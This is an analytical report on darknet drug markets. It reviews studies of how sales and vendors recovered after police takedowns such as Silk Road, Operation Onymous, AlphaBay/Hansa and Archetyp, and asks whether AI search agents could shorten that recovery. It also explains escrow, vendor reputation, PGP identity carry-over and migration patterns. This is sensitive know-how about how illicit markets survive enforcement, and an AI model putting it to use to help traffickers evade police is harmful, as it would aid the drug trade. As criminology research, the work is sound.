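# Could AI Search Agents Speed the Recovery of Illicit Supply Networks After Police Takedowns?

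## What are darknet markets, takedowns and AI search agents?

A darknet market is a website, reachable only through anonymity software, where many vendors (sellers with accounts on the site) sell mostly illegal goods. Drugs dominate the trade, while stolen card data and other supplies for fraud make up a smaller share. Silk Road, the first darknet market to succeed on a large scale, opened in February 2011. Police closed it in October 2013 and have since closed many of its successors. In these closures, called takedowns, police seize a market's servers, arrest its operators or both.

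When police seize a darknet market, most of its vendors typically remain free and still have stock, and their customers still want to buy. Many of them move to another market, which researchers call migration. Recovery is usually measured by recovery time, the time from a closure until a stated measure, such as sales or vendor numbers, returns to a stated level. Studies of past takedowns mostly put it at weeks or months. It might be shorter if vendors and buyers used AI systems to search for and compare their options. Nobody appears to have measured this effect, so an answer has to be inferred from what delayed vendors in the past and what AI systems can do about each cause of delay.

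### How a darknet market works

Shortis, Aldridge and Barratt (2020), in *Drug cryptomarket futures*, compare a darknet market to eBay or Amazon Marketplace. Vendors sell the goods, while the operators provide the site, collect the ratings, settle disputes and take a commission on each sale. Christin (2012), in *Traveling the Silk Road*, estimated that in the first half of 2012 Silk Road's vendors had revenue of about $1.2 million a month and its operators earned about $92,000 a month in commission, a little under 8 percent.

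Darknet markets rely on their hosting and payment methods for anonymity. Most run on Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers to hide the visitor's and server's internet addresses from each other. Police therefore cannot simply look up the location of a market's server. To find Silk Road's server, they combined undercover accounts among the staff with digital traces left by the founder, Ross Ulbricht. Buyers pay in a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin, which doesn't require a bank or card company to check their identity. However, the goods travel by ordinary post, so police can still intervene physically at that stage.

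Christin described how an order worked on Silk Road in 2012. The buyer sent payment in bitcoin to the market, which held it in escrow, meaning that the market or a third party keeps the payment until the buyer confirms delivery. The market told the vendor that the money had arrived. The vendor then posted the parcel and marked the order as shipped, at which point Silk Road erased the delivery address from its records. When the parcel came, the buyer told the market to release the money, and the vendor received it less commission. The buyer also left a score from one to five and a comment. If the buyer forgot to release the money, Silk Road did so automatically after a set period. If the buyer and vendor disagreed about whether anything had arrived, the operators decided who got the money.

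As an exception, vendors with more than 35 completed sales and over a month on the site could ask buyers to release payment before delivery. Silk Road discouraged the practice and banned it for new vendors because it exposed buyers to the risk that escrow removes.

Escrow protects buyer and vendor from each other, but it does little to protect either from the market. When police closed Silk Road, they confiscated all the money in escrow. Some later markets offered escrow in which any two of the three parties (buyer, vendor and market) could release a payment, so the buyer and vendor could still access the funds if the market disappeared. Evolution, one of the two largest markets of 2014, advertised this feature. According to *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015), it did not work as intended and few people used it, and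 in March 2015 Evolution's operators left with the deposits.

### Why a reputation is worth money

A buyer on a darknet market cannot inspect the goods, does not know who the vendor is and has no court to go to, so the buyer has little to judge by except the vendor's record of past sales. Ruiter (2019), in *Reputation influences collaboration within cryptomarket for drugs*, summarises an analysis of Silk Road transactions by Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten, who found that vendors with better ratings asked higher prices and sold faster than vendors with poor ratings or none.

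Later findings are more mixed. A meta-analysis cited in *The Risk Creates the Reward* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025) found that good ratings raised prices on average, but about 41 percent of the studies showed no effect or a negative one. Holtkamp and colleagues suspected that the effect depends on the product. They examined 10,465 drug sales on the market Silk Road 3.1 and found that ratings affected prices more for non-prescription drugs than for prescription ones, whose quality buyers can already judge partly from the manufacturer's packaging and markings. They also cite studies in which a vendor's reputation mattered most for a customer's first order and hardly at all after that. If that holds generally, a market closure hurts a vendor's sales to new customers more than sales to regular customers who manage to find the vendor again.

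Vendors behave as if their ratings are valuable. Soska and Christin found that vendors who temporarily stopped selling an item often left the listing up at a prohibitive price, sometimes millions of dollars, because deleting it would also delete its reviews. They also found that, of the 9,386 sellers they identified across 16 markets, about 70 percent never sold more than $1,000 worth of goods, while the top 1 percent accounted for 51.5 percent of all sales. Total trade can therefore recover if a fairly small number of large vendors return, even if hundreds of small ones never do.

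The ratings are stored on the market's server and go offline with it, but the vendor keeps a PGP key and can use it to prove on a new market that they are the same vendor. PGP is an encryption program that gives each user a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which the user keeps secret. Buyers use the public key to encrypt messages that only the vendor can read. The vendor can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone who has the old public key can check the signature. A rival can copy the vendor's name but can't produce the signature without the private key.

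This works only for vendors who had already published a key. Soska and Christin found valid keys for roughly two thirds to three quarters of vendors on the original Silk Road, so a sizeable minority lacked this proof in October 2013. By early 2015, close to 90 percent of vendors on the two leading markets had a valid key.

### How markets close

Most markets end in ways other than takedowns, though takedowns get the publicity. In an exit scam, the operators disappear with their users' money. In a voluntary closure, they shut the market down, usually gradually, and users have a chance to withdraw what they are owed. *Survival analysis of lifespans, deaths, and predictive factors of Tor-Bitcoin darknet markets*, a dataset of market closures, adds a category for markets that shut after a hack or after someone exposed the operators, and counts a closure as voluntary only if users had no known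 losses. Shortis and colleagues report that of 78 closures with a known cause up to 2018, 36 were exit scams and only seven were confirmed takedowns.

Markets do not last long. *Darknet markets*, a summary by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), gives an average lifespan of one year and four months between 2010 and 2023. Vendors have often had to move, most of the time for reasons other than police action. Morgenthaler and Childs, who study these markets at Griffith University in Australia, call disruption routine for the people who use them.

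The way a market closes probably affects how hard it is to move to another one, since it determines what people lose. A voluntary closure leaves time to recover money and tell customers where to go next. In an exit scam, the operators take the money, which gives users a reason to distrust the next operator. After a takedown the money is usually gone too, and vendors must also worry that police now hold the market's records.

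Real cases do not always fit one category. Wall Street Market's operators took about $11 million from escrow in April 2019, and German police closed the site days later, at the end of a two-year investigation. One closure can also follow another before the effects of the first have passed. According to Cyber Daily's *Prominent darknet market disappears, exit scam most likely answer* (2025), many users of the drug market Archetyp moved to a rival, Abacus, after police closed Archetyp in June 2025, and Abacus went offline within weeks. UNODC also attributes the end of Abacus to an exit scam, and reports that the market had allegedly controlled over 70 percent of darknet sales in bitcoin. Anyone measuring recovery from the Archetyp takedown has to account for the loss of Abacus as well.

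Four police actions provide most of the evidence on recovery or are directly relevant to current practice. The figures for the most recent one come from *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025), a statement by Eurojust, the European Union agency that coordinated the case.

| Date | Markets closed | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Silk Road | About 1,400 vendors; about $300,000 in sales a day | Soska and Christin |
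| November 2014 (Operation Onymous) | Six markets, including Silk Road 2.0 | $200,000–250,000 a day on Silk Road 2.0 alone | Shortis and colleagues; Soska and Christin |
| July 2017 | AlphaBay and Hansa (Dutch police had been running Hansa in secret) | Over $600,000 a day on AlphaBay at its peak | Shortis and colleagues |
| June 2025 | Archetyp | About 3,200 vendors; over 600,000 users; at least €250 million in sales over its life | Eurojust |

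The sizes are not directly comparable. Archetyp's total averages about €135,000 a day over the five years it was open. That is less than Silk Road was taking when it closed, but the average hides any growth towards the end.

Police also target users without closing a market. Between May 2025 and October 2026, police from 14 countries worked with Europol to arrest 354 sellers and customers, as Zorz (2026) reports in *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*. These arrests are not takedowns in the sense used here, but they affect recovery because vendors in custody do not move to other markets.

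### What an AI search agent is

An AI search agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write it) that can search for information and act through tools over many steps. Given a goal, it breaks the goal into smaller questions, writes search queries for them, opens the resulting pages and pulls out the relevant passages. It then compares the passages and searches again if they conflict or leave a gap. Once it has enough information, it writes an answer or, if its user and developer allow it, takes an action such as filling in a form, sending a message or running code.

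A search engine handles one part of this loop by taking a query and returning a ranked list of pages. The person does everything else. Suppose a criminologist wants to know how far sales had recovered three months after each major takedown. A search engine will find a dozen papers, but the criminologist still has to read them, notice that one counts sales and another counts vendors, and look for a third paper where the two disagree. An AI search agent can attempt all of that and return a table, which may contain errors. The agent saves time on reading and comparing, and it saves more when there are more pages to go through.

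The agent can use only the sources and tools someone has connected it to. Ordinary search engines do not index darknet markets, so an agent that relies on these engines cannot search the markets either. It can still read public discussion about the markets, which has often included news of closures and replacements.

People displaced by earlier takedowns already had search tools. From 2014 until its administrator closed it in December 2017, a search engine called Grams let users look up vendors and products across several markets at once. Shortis and colleagues judge that it was especially useful for finding vendors who had moved after a market closed. People could also use public forums and comparison sites, several of which have since shut or been banned. The relevant measure of AI's effect is therefore uplift, which is how much better or faster people do a task with an AI system than with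 the tools they already had. Uplift might be small compared with a working Grams. It could be larger now that information is more scattered, but that is an untested guess about how well people can search without AI.

### Which supply networks the evidence covers

In this report, "illicit supply network" mostly means online retail drug sales, because the available data cover those sales. The phrase could also cover anything from a street dealer to a cocaine shipping route. Many darknet markets require a review for every order, and these reviews are public and dated, so researchers can count them to estimate daily sales. But AlphaBay did not require reviews, so Soska and Christin decided not to estimate its sales.

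Most of this trade appears to be retail. Soska and Christin argue that darknet vendors compete mainly with street dealers. In their data, cannabis, ecstasy and cocaine products made up about 70 percent of sales. But Shortis and colleagues cite an estimate that just over a quarter of Silk Road's drug revenue came from purchases above $1,000, some presumably made by dealers buying stock. Vendors on English-language markets are mostly in North America, Europe and Australia, with few or none in the countries that produce cocaine or heroin.

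The darknet's share of the whole drug trade is much less certain. Shortis and colleagues write that the global trade must be at least 3,000 times larger than darknet sales. Holtkamp and colleagues, citing UNODC, state that as much as 10 percent of the global trade now takes place online. The online figure may well include sales through social media and messaging apps, which would explain part of the gap, but the two estimates are too far apart to rely on either.

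Nearly all the detailed studies cover English-language markets, but UNODC reports that the largest darknet markets of 2025 mainly served Russian-speaking customers. Little is known about whether those markets recover in the same way.

Wholesale trafficking resembles darknet markets even less. An importer who loses a supplier has no public catalogue of rated replacements, and probably depends on personal contacts that no search would find. This suggests that an AI search agent would have far less information to use, though the darknet data cannot show whether that is true.

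## How quickly does trade recover after a market closes?

Sales on darknet markets have usually recovered within one to six months of a major takedown, though published recovery times are as short as three days. The estimates vary partly because researchers measured different things and defined recovery differently.

Suppose darknet markets together sell $300,000 of goods a day, and daily sales grow by $10,000 every month. Police then close a market, and sales fall to $200,000 a day. A researcher could say that trade has recovered when sales start to rise again, when they return to $300,000, or when they reach the level they would have had without the takedown, which after six months would be $360,000. The last definition best measures the takedown's effect, but it requires an estimate of what sales would have been. Most published figures use one of the other two, and they come mainly from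 years when the trade was growing fast. Regardless of what the police did, a growing trade returns to its old level sooner than a stagnant one.

### How long sales stayed down

Soska and Christin have the most complete data on the closures of 2013 and 2014. They took 1,908 snapshots of 35 markets and estimated sales on 16 of them from buyers' reviews, counting each review as the sale of one unit at the listed price. The estimates are minimums, because a buyer who ordered five units still left one review. They still seem to be good estimates. A leaked page of one vendor's sales on the market Agora showed $3,460 for a single day, and Soska and Christin had estimated $3,408.

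By late January 2014, less than four months after the Silk Road takedown, sales were far above their earlier level. Two existing competitors, Black Market Reloaded and Sheep Marketplace, had taken in much of the displaced trade, and Soska and Christin believe this made up for the loss of Silk Road within weeks. Both markets closed around the end of November, Sheep apparently in an exit scam, and several would-be replacements failed quickly. Newer markets, above all Silk Road 2.0, then raised total sales to their January high. A large theft on Silk Road 2.0 followed, and sales fell until April.

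The January comparison has some weak points. Soska and Christin had no Silk Road data after mid-August 2013, so their "before" level dates from that summer. The January figure adds up several markets, but the "before" level consists almost entirely of Silk Road's sales, even though Black Market Reloaded was already open. This exaggerates the growth, though probably not by much, since Silk Road's competitors were far smaller. Soska and Christin's charts also show 30-day averages, which make short interruptions look smaller. If all trade stopped for a week and then resumed in full, a 30-day average would fall by only 23 percent.

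Soska and Christin found that buyers moved to Agora and Evolution immediately after Operation Onymous in November 2014, and that total sales were back above half their previous level within weeks. They collected too little data from February 2015 onwards to tell when the rest returned. Sales had reached a record of up to $650,000 a day that autumn, so half that level was still slightly more than Silk Road's daily sales before its own takedown.

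Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, studied the same operation and found a slower start to the recovery. They followed three markets that police seized (Silk Road 2.0, Cloud-Nine and Hydra) and two that survived (Agora and Evolution) for 62 weeks. The weekly number of reviews fell for nine weeks, including on the surviving markets, then rebounded in the first week of January 2015. They report that sales two months after the operation were about twice their level before it, and that Evolution eventually accounted for about 72 percent of all reviews.

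The two accounts of November and December 2014 are hard to reconcile. Soska and Christin's data are probably better for those weeks, because they visited most markets every two or three days and estimated how many reviews they were missing. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni used another researcher's archive, which held between zero and four copies of a given market per week, and they could not tell how complete each copy was. This matters because Soska and Christin report that a single pass over Agora typically captured less than half of its reviews. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni considered the archive too patchy for formal before-and-after tests, so they looked only at broad trends. They also had only one winter of data, so they could not separate the effect of the operation from any seasonal slump that ended in the new year.

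Prices give an indirect check on whether drugs became scarce. Economists often treat enforcement like a tax because it raises the risk of selling, and vendors pass the cost on to buyers. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni compared each listing's price with its price a week earlier and found no increase after Onymous. The number of listings on Agora and Evolution also held steady, so buyers who went there probably had plenty to choose from. Price data would not reveal whether vendors kept their prices but quietly sent smaller or weaker amounts, a possibility Décary-Hétu and Giommoni point out.

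Police closed AlphaBay and Hansa in July 2017, and estimates of how long trade took to recover differ widely between two kinds of data. *A distributed resilience among darknet markets* (Dittus, 2017), which draws on reviews collected at the time, reports that weekly trade returned to its earlier level in less than a month. *Does Shutting Down Dark Web Markets Kill People?* (Stanley, 2026) cites figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. In those figures, Bitcoin payments to and from darknet markets fell by about 60 percent and took about six months to recover, and the total for 2018 was $603 million, compared with about $700 million for 2017.

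The shorter estimate is probably too short. Buyers often post reviews days or weeks after they order, so many reviews of AlphaBay's last sales never appeared, and AlphaBay did not require reviews. Both gaps lower the level that later sales had to reach to count as a recovery. The reviews Dittus reports on also end in July, less than two weeks after Hansa closed. The six-month estimate may be too long. Chainalysis can count only the markets it has identified, so it would at first miss trade that moved to a new or obscure market.

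The mix of products sold took longer to recover than total sales. Soska and Christin found that cannabis, normally about a quarter of sales, rose to as much as half after Silk Road's closure, after the loss of Black Market Reloaded and Sheep, after the theft on Silk Road 2.0 and after Onymous. Each time, the usual mix returned in two to three months. They suggest that vendors and buyers felt less safe and favoured a drug that carries lighter punishment. That is plausible, but part of the change in October 2013 may reflect gaps in the data. Silk Road had closed and they had no usable sales figures for Sheep, so their data came largely from one market, Black Market Reloaded. The 30-day average would also make any disturbance appear to last up to a month longer.

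### How many vendors came back

The number of vendors recovered more slowly than sales did, at least by the estimates that show the fastest sales recovery, and many vendors from the seized markets never reappeared under a recognisable name.

*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* (Van Buskirk, Bruno and colleagues, 2017) uses almost 1,150 weekly snapshots of 39 markets, collected between October 2013 and November 2015. The researchers counted the different vendor names in each month and fitted an interrupted time series, a regression that estimates how much the count changed at the time of an event and how much its growth rate changed afterwards. Operation Onymous coincided with a drop of 627 vendors, and Evolution's exit scam in March 2015 with a drop of 910. The growth rate did not change significantly after either event.

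This result does not include a recovery time, but one can be estimated by assuming that the number of vendors falls by 627 and then grows at its old rate. If that rate were 100 additional vendors a month, the number would return to its earlier level in a little over six months. It would still be 627 below its earlier trend, and would stay there unless growth sped up. Measured against that trend, a takedown can set the trade back permanently even if the number of vendors soon passes its old peak.

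The finding about growth is also less firm than the one about the two drops. Onymous and the Evolution scam were four months apart, so the growth rate between them is based on about four monthly figures, and a test on so few points would detect only a large change. But in an earlier bulletin, written seven months after the scam, the same team had judged that markets had not recovered as quickly as they had after Onymous (Van Buskirk, Roxburgh and colleagues, 2015, in *Drugs and the Internet*). Small markets grew (one, Abraxas, went from 9 vendors to 284 in six months), but the larger ones stayed about the same size. Blackmailers and rivals were also knocking markets offline in those months. The team recorded a market it couldn't reach as missing data, which makes it harder to tell vendors who had left from vendors on a site that was down that day.

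Décary-Hétu and Giommoni tried to follow individual vendors through Onymous. They took everyone who had made a sale in the five weeks before it, then looked for the same or nearly the same names on the two surviving markets, Agora and Evolution. Of the vendors who had sold only on the seized markets, 6 percent were selling on Agora or Evolution after four weeks and 8 percent after twelve. The figures were 75 and 81 percent for vendors who had sold only on Agora or Evolution, and 86 and 89 percent for those who had sold on both seized and surviving markets.

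The 8 percent figure almost certainly underestimates how many vendors kept selling. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni matched names only, so they counted vendors who changed names to evade the police, moved to a market outside the sample, or waited more than twelve weeks to resume as having stopped. But missed matches cannot easily explain the gap between 8 and 81 percent unless most displaced vendors changed their names and so gave up their reputations. The figures for the surviving markets also show that about 5 percent of the group were absent after four weeks and back after eight.

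Sales could rebound without these vendors because others took their place. New vendors kept signing up, although fewer did so each week until the start of 2015. Sales had been spreading across more and more vendors before Onymous, but that trend stopped afterwards. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni conclude that buyers had become more cautious and were favouring a smaller number of vendors they trusted.

In their discussion, they write that the total number of active vendors nearly returned to its old level within a month, but their weekly counts better fit a recovery about four months after the operation. The counts decline until December and come close to October's peak again only when the data end in March 2015.

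### What the nine-day figure measures

The study with the largest dataset found the shortest recovery time. *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti et al., 2020) examined 24 market closures between 2013 and 2019 and concluded that total volume dropped after each one but recovered within 9 days on average, with a median of 3 days. The data covered 133 million Bitcoin transactions among 38 million users. Bitcoin's public ledger records every payment but lists addresses instead of names. Chainalysis, which prepared the data, groups addresses that seem to belong to the same user and identifies the groups that belong to markets.

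ElBahrawy and colleagues looked for recovery in a change in the direction of trade, not a return to its old level. They used moving average convergence divergence, an indicator that stock traders use to spot such changes. The appendix to their 2019 preprint describes the calculation. They took the average weekly volume over 12 weeks, giving recent weeks more weight, and subtracted the same kind of average over 26 weeks. They then smoothed that difference over 9 weeks and subtracted the smoothed version from the unsmoothed one. The result falls when trade is slowing compared with its recent past and rises when the slowdown eases. After each closure, the indicator fell and then rose, and they took the rise as a sign of recovery. The main text of the published version gives the 9-day figure without naming any level that volume had to regain.

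An indicator of this kind can signal a recovery that has not happened. Suppose volume is steady at $100 a week, then drops permanently to $40. With the standard weights, the indicator falls for four weeks, starts to rise in the fifth and is above zero by the fifteenth. It rises because the averages move toward the lower level, even though trade is still down 60 percent.

In that example the false signal takes more than a month to appear, so it does not explain a median of three days. The median is probably that short because of which closures were included. ElBahrawy and colleagues' list includes AlphaBay, whose addresses sent and received over $1.1 billion, but also House of Lions, which handled about $1,700 in total, and Acropolis, which handled about $23,000. Closing a market that small barely affects total volume, so ordinary fluctuation will turn the indicator upwards within days. The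 closures also overlap. Three happened on the day of Operation Onymous, and Acropolis, AlphaBay, House of Lions and Hansa all closed within three weeks of each other in July 2017.

A recovery time as short as three days is also hard to reconcile with weekly data. Such a short time could be measured only if each day's value were a running total for the past week, and three days after a closure, more than half of that total would still come from before the closure.

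The six-month estimate for AlphaBay and Hansa, which comes from the same company's tracing of Bitcoin, is a further check on the 9-day average. Over 24 closures, that average implies a total of 216 days, but AlphaBay and Hansa alone would account for 360 if each took about 180 days to recover. Both figures can be right only if they measure different things. The 9 days are best read as the time until volume stopped falling or fluctuated upwards, and the six months as the time until it returned to roughly its previous level.

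It is also unclear which payments the volume includes. In the first draft of the paper, which still gave the recovery time as "typically within 9.5 days", ElBahrawy and colleagues noted that they had counted volume across the whole network around the markets. That network includes payments between market users and other people, which may have nothing to do with darknet trade and would continue whether or not a market closed. The published version omits this note, and its chart shows the volume of the markets' own addresses.

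In the preprint of this study, ElBahrawy and colleagues state that five days after a closure, 85 percent of the expected number of returning users were dealing with another market. In the published version, they instead state that the "median normalised value of returning users" was 0.85. For each day, they counted the users who were active that day and had also been active in the week before, then divided by the count on the day of the closure. As they define it, the measure covers all users, including those who were never on the closed market. If a market with 15 percent of the active users closed and none of them moved, the value would still be about 0.85. The figure shows that overall activity held up well, but it is not a good measure of how many displaced users found a new market.

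### Who moves, and where they go

ElBahrawy and colleagues have stronger evidence about the users who did move. They defined migrants as users who began trading on another market only after their own had closed, and compared them with users who did not. Over all the transactions in the data, the median migrant had exchanged $3,883, about ten times the $387 exchanged by the median non-migrant. On the closed market alone, the gap was smaller, with medians of $263 for migrants and $74 for non-migrants.

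Heavy traders therefore keep the trade going after a closure, and the users who leave are mostly those who were spending or earning little. This helps explain how sales volume can hold up while many people leave. It also suggests that a tool that made it easier to move to another market might bring back many light users but add little to total sales, though no one has tested this.

In the first week after a closure, a single market took in 66 percent of migrants on average, and only 4 percent joined more than one. If users had chosen at random among the open markets, they would have spread out far more widely. The leading destination's share of total volume began to rise after two days and levelled off after about six, at 27 percent, more than double its previous share.

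An outsider could narrow down where users would go after a closure, but not predict it with certainty. Excluding Russian-language markets, which few displaced users joined, the largest remaining market by volume was the main destination in 41 percent of closures. The market that already shared the most users with the closed one was the main destination in 36 percent. Most migrants had evidently chosen a market within a week, with help from forums, news sites and other users. In those years, at least, a faster search would have saved them little time in choosing.

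This convergence does not always produce a new leading market. Agora closed over security concerns in August 2015, after Evolution's exit scam. Australia's National Drug and Alcohol Research Centre (NDARC, 2016) reported that several smaller markets then grew, some to nearly the size of Agora and Evolution, but none had taken the lead by early 2016. Users can move to one market in the first week and still spread out over the following months, particularly if that market is often offline.

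### The recovery times compared

| Closure | What recovered | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road, 2013 | Sales, to far above the earlier level | Under 4 months | Soska and Christin |
| Four closures and thefts, 2013–2014 | Usual mix of products | 2–3 months | Soska and Christin |
| Onymous, 2014 | Sales, to over half the earlier level | "Within weeks" | Soska and Christin |
| Onymous, 2014 | Number of reviews, to renewed growth | 9 weeks | Décary-Hétu and Giommoni |
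| Onymous, 2014 | Active vendors, to near the earlier peak | 1 month (their discussion) or about 4 (their counts) | Décary-Hétu and Giommoni |
| Onymous, 2014, and Evolution, 2015 | Growth in vendor numbers | No slowdown detected; no time given | Van Buskirk and colleagues |
| AlphaBay and Hansa, 2017 | Trade estimated from reviews, to the earlier level | Under 1 month | Dittus |
| AlphaBay and Hansa, 2017 | Bitcoin payments, to near the earlier level | About 6 months | Stanley |
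| 24 closures, 2013–2019 | Bitcoin volume, to an upward turn | 9 days on average; median 3 | ElBahrawy and colleagues |

Estimates of recovery time vary partly because they track events that happen at different times after a closure. A displaced buyer first sends bitcoin to an account on another market, and the payment appears in the ledger within the hour, before the buyer has ordered anything. The buyer then places an order and reviews it after the parcel arrives, so review counts lag behind payments by days or weeks. A vendor who waits until the arrests are over may not appear in any count for months.

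The size of the closed market also matters. Silk Road, the Onymous markets and AlphaBay each held a large share of the trade, and after they closed, sales mostly took months to return to an earlier level. These cases are the better starting point for asking what AI search agents could speed up, because police usually target large markets and because there is almost no delay to shorten when sales start rising again within days.

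All these closures date from 2019 or earlier. The Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*, about the 2025 takedown of Archetyp, describes recovery as a routine that vendors and users now know well, which might make it faster than it was in 2013. Bitcoin data would be a poor way to check, because many darknet markets now take Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides who paid whom and how much, and Chainalysis's Bitcoin figures leave that trade out. If a takedown pushed buyers from a market that took Bitcoin to one that took only Monero, the Bitcoin data would show a lasting loss even if they all kept buying.

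## Why did the Hansa operation disrupt vendors more than other takedowns?

The Hansa operation probably disrupted vendors more because Dutch police had secretly run the market before closing it, so vendors had to assume that police could identify them. The username and PGP key that normally carry a vendor's reputation to the next market could also lead police to the vendor. Some vendors seem to have dropped both and started again without a reputation. The evidence comes mainly from one study of 220 vendor accounts, and other factors could explain part of its findings.

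### The events of June and July 2017

Dutch police took control of Hansa on 20 June 2017. *Crypto-market enforcement* (Afilipoaie and Shortis, 2018) reports that German police arrested the two administrators, and the Dutch team copied the market's database and code from servers in Lithuania to its own. Hansa stayed online and its users noticed nothing. *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) describes how police also turned off the encryption of private messages to collect more information, and could then read buyers' street addresses.

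On 5 July, US agencies closed AlphaBay, then the largest darknet market. Thai police arrested its administrator, Alexandre Cazes, the same day, according to *AlphaBay, The Largest Online 'dark Market,' Shut Down* (2017), a statement by the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The agencies announced nothing at the time. Petra Haandrikman, who led the Dutch team, told the computer crime news site KrebsOnSecurity (2017) that the FBI wanted the closure to look like an exit scam, so that users would move to another market, learn that police ran it, and no longer feel safe on any market.

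The first part of the plan worked. After AlphaBay closed, new registrations on Hansa rose eightfold, so the people who moved fastest were the first to come under police observation. Dittus found that sales on Hansa, until then a small part of the trade, more than doubled in the week after the closure. Police closed registration for a few days to keep up with the orders. Other markets had done the same after a rival closed, and nobody became suspicious.

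On 20 July, police closed Hansa and revealed both operations. They said they had controlled the market for 27 days, slightly less than the dates imply. According to police figures reported by DutchNews.nl (2017), they had monitored more than 50,000 transactions, passed about 10,000 foreign buyers' addresses to Europol, and given more than 500 Dutch addresses to couriers and postal services so they could stop deliveries. Van Wegberg and Verburgh use the name Operation Bayonet for both actions, while Afilipoaie and Shortis use it only for the AlphaBay closure.

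### The new vendors on Dream Market

Van Wegberg and Verburgh looked for displaced vendors on Dream Market, which became the largest market after the two closures. They had been copying its user forum since January 2014. Each user's page showed when the user had registered and whether they were a vendor. In early 2017, about 20 people joined the forum each day. From July, more than 60 joined each day, and on some days as many as 180. Between 1 July and 1 September, 220 vendors registered.

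For each of these vendors, the researchers searched Grams, the search engine that covered several markets, for other accounts with the same username or PGP key. They treated a vendor with no match as new.

| Earlier accounts found | Share of the 220 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaBay only | 50% | 110 |
| Hansa only | 2% | 4 |
| Both | 8% | 18 |
| None | 40% | 89 |

In their text, van Wegberg and Verburgh put AlphaBay's share at 40 percent, but this looks like a mistake. The table follows their chart, which fits their count of 131 of the 220 vendors, or 60 percent, linked to AlphaBay, Hansa or both. *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market*, an earlier factsheet by van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues for the Dutch research organisation TNO, also fits the chart. It covered the 195 vendors who had registered by 15 August and linked 117 of them, again 60 percent,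 to one or both markets.

Of the 131 linked vendors, 66 percent had changed neither their username nor their key. Another 20 percent had changed only the key, 8 percent only the username, and 6 percent both. The researchers identified this last group only because the vendors made mistakes that connected their old and new accounts. Anyone who changed both without such a mistake would have counted as new. The 66 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of old vendors who kept their identity. If all of the roughly 89 "new" vendors were old ones, the share would be 39 percent.

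The factsheet gives a lower figure, 54 percent, for vendors who changed nothing, but the difference is probably an arithmetic error. It lists 26 percent who changed keys, 14 percent who changed usernames and 6 percent who did both, and subtracting all three from 100 leaves 54. If the first two shares already include the vendors who did both, this subtracts those vendors three times. Subtracting them once leaves 66 percent who changed nothing, the same as in the later study.

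The timing is the main evidence that Hansa's closure changed what vendors did. Many AlphaBay vendors arrived right after AlphaBay closed, and few more came after late July. Around 22 July, arrivals from Hansa levelled off while the number of new vendors kept growing. According to the factsheet, no vendors registered on 22 or 23 July. Van Wegberg and Verburgh infer that many vendors were now starting again from nothing instead of moving under their old names.

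### What users feared

Online discussion from those weeks suggests that the police announcement changed what people worried about. In *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches*, Bradley and Stringhini (2019) compared posts from two periods on two since-banned Reddit forums. From 1–12 July, users were speculating about an exit scam, a police operation or a technical fault. By 13–31 July, news of Cazes's arrest and death had reached the forums. The share of contributors reporting financial losses fell from over 60 percent in the first period to 13 percent in the second, while more contributors worried about what police now knew. Some wrote that losing their data was worse than losing their cryptocurrency.

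The Hansa operation also made some users suspect that the next popular market might be a trap. Hansa had been the most recommended alternative to AlphaBay, largely because users thought its escrow system would protect them from an exit scam, but escrow was no defence against police running the market. Dream Market was the obvious next choice, but it was often offline, and the other markets had too few vendors. More information would not necessarily have helped users choose, since Hansa had looked good on the information they had.

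Even so, most people who stated a plan said they would carry on. In the first period, 132 comments dealt with whether to keep trading. Only two of the commenters said they would leave for good, and seven said they would take a break. In the second period, about 15 percent of the comments that stated a plan came from people who intended to stop. Many of the others set conditions, such as buying only small amounts from vendors they already trusted.

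Some users played down the danger by pointing to Operation Hyperion in 2016, in which police contacted known buyers and vendors, mostly to warn them. Many of those contacted said police had relied on purchases from before 2014. Police used the Hansa data much sooner. The DEA (2018) announced that US and Dutch officers had visited suspected opioid buyers at home by February 2018.

Bradley and Stringhini could not tell which commenters traded on darknet markets or whether they were telling the truth, and their figures combine buyers with vendors. People who had quit or feared arrest had less reason to keep posting, so the true share who stopped may have been higher than 15 percent.

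### What it costs to start again

Van Wegberg and colleagues compared a vendor who starts over to a Michelin-starred restaurant that changes its name, location and phone number, and predicted that the vendor's business "will implode". Other research suggests a smaller loss that lasts about three months.

*Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2021) used PGP keys to track vendors who moved from Evolution to Agora after Evolution's exit scam in March 2015. These vendors had to open new accounts without any ratings, and their prices fell by up to 9 percent on average. The drop was largest seven to nine weeks after the move and disappeared after 12 to 13 weeks, about as long as a new vendor needed to earn a high rating. The average vendor lost about $4,800 in revenue.

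These vendors had lost their ratings but kept their keys, so old customers could still recognise them. A vendor who also drops the username and key loses those regular customers, at least until the vendor finds a safe way to contact them. For such a vendor, three months and $4,800 are probably low estimates. Finding a new market on the first day would not remove the delay, because a new account has to complete sales before it can collect reviews.

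Norbutas, Ruiter and Corten (2020), in *Reputation transferability across contexts*, found a similar advantage in keeping an identity. They linked accounts across Abraxas, Agora and AlphaBay, using more than 7,500 seller accounts and 2.5 million reviews. Vendors who brought a reputation from an earlier market did better than vendors without one. However, most vendors who kept their identity had already been successful, so better products or service may explain part of their advantage.

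If ability matters that much, an experienced vendor under a new name could recover faster than a real beginner. *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* (Cuevas and Christin, 2024) offers some support for this. Across eight markets, vendors with better ratings tended to last longer, but ratings were not the main predictor of later income. The vendors who ended up earning the most had usually made money quickly after joining. An experienced vendor who still has stock and suppliers is well placed to do that.

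### Other explanations

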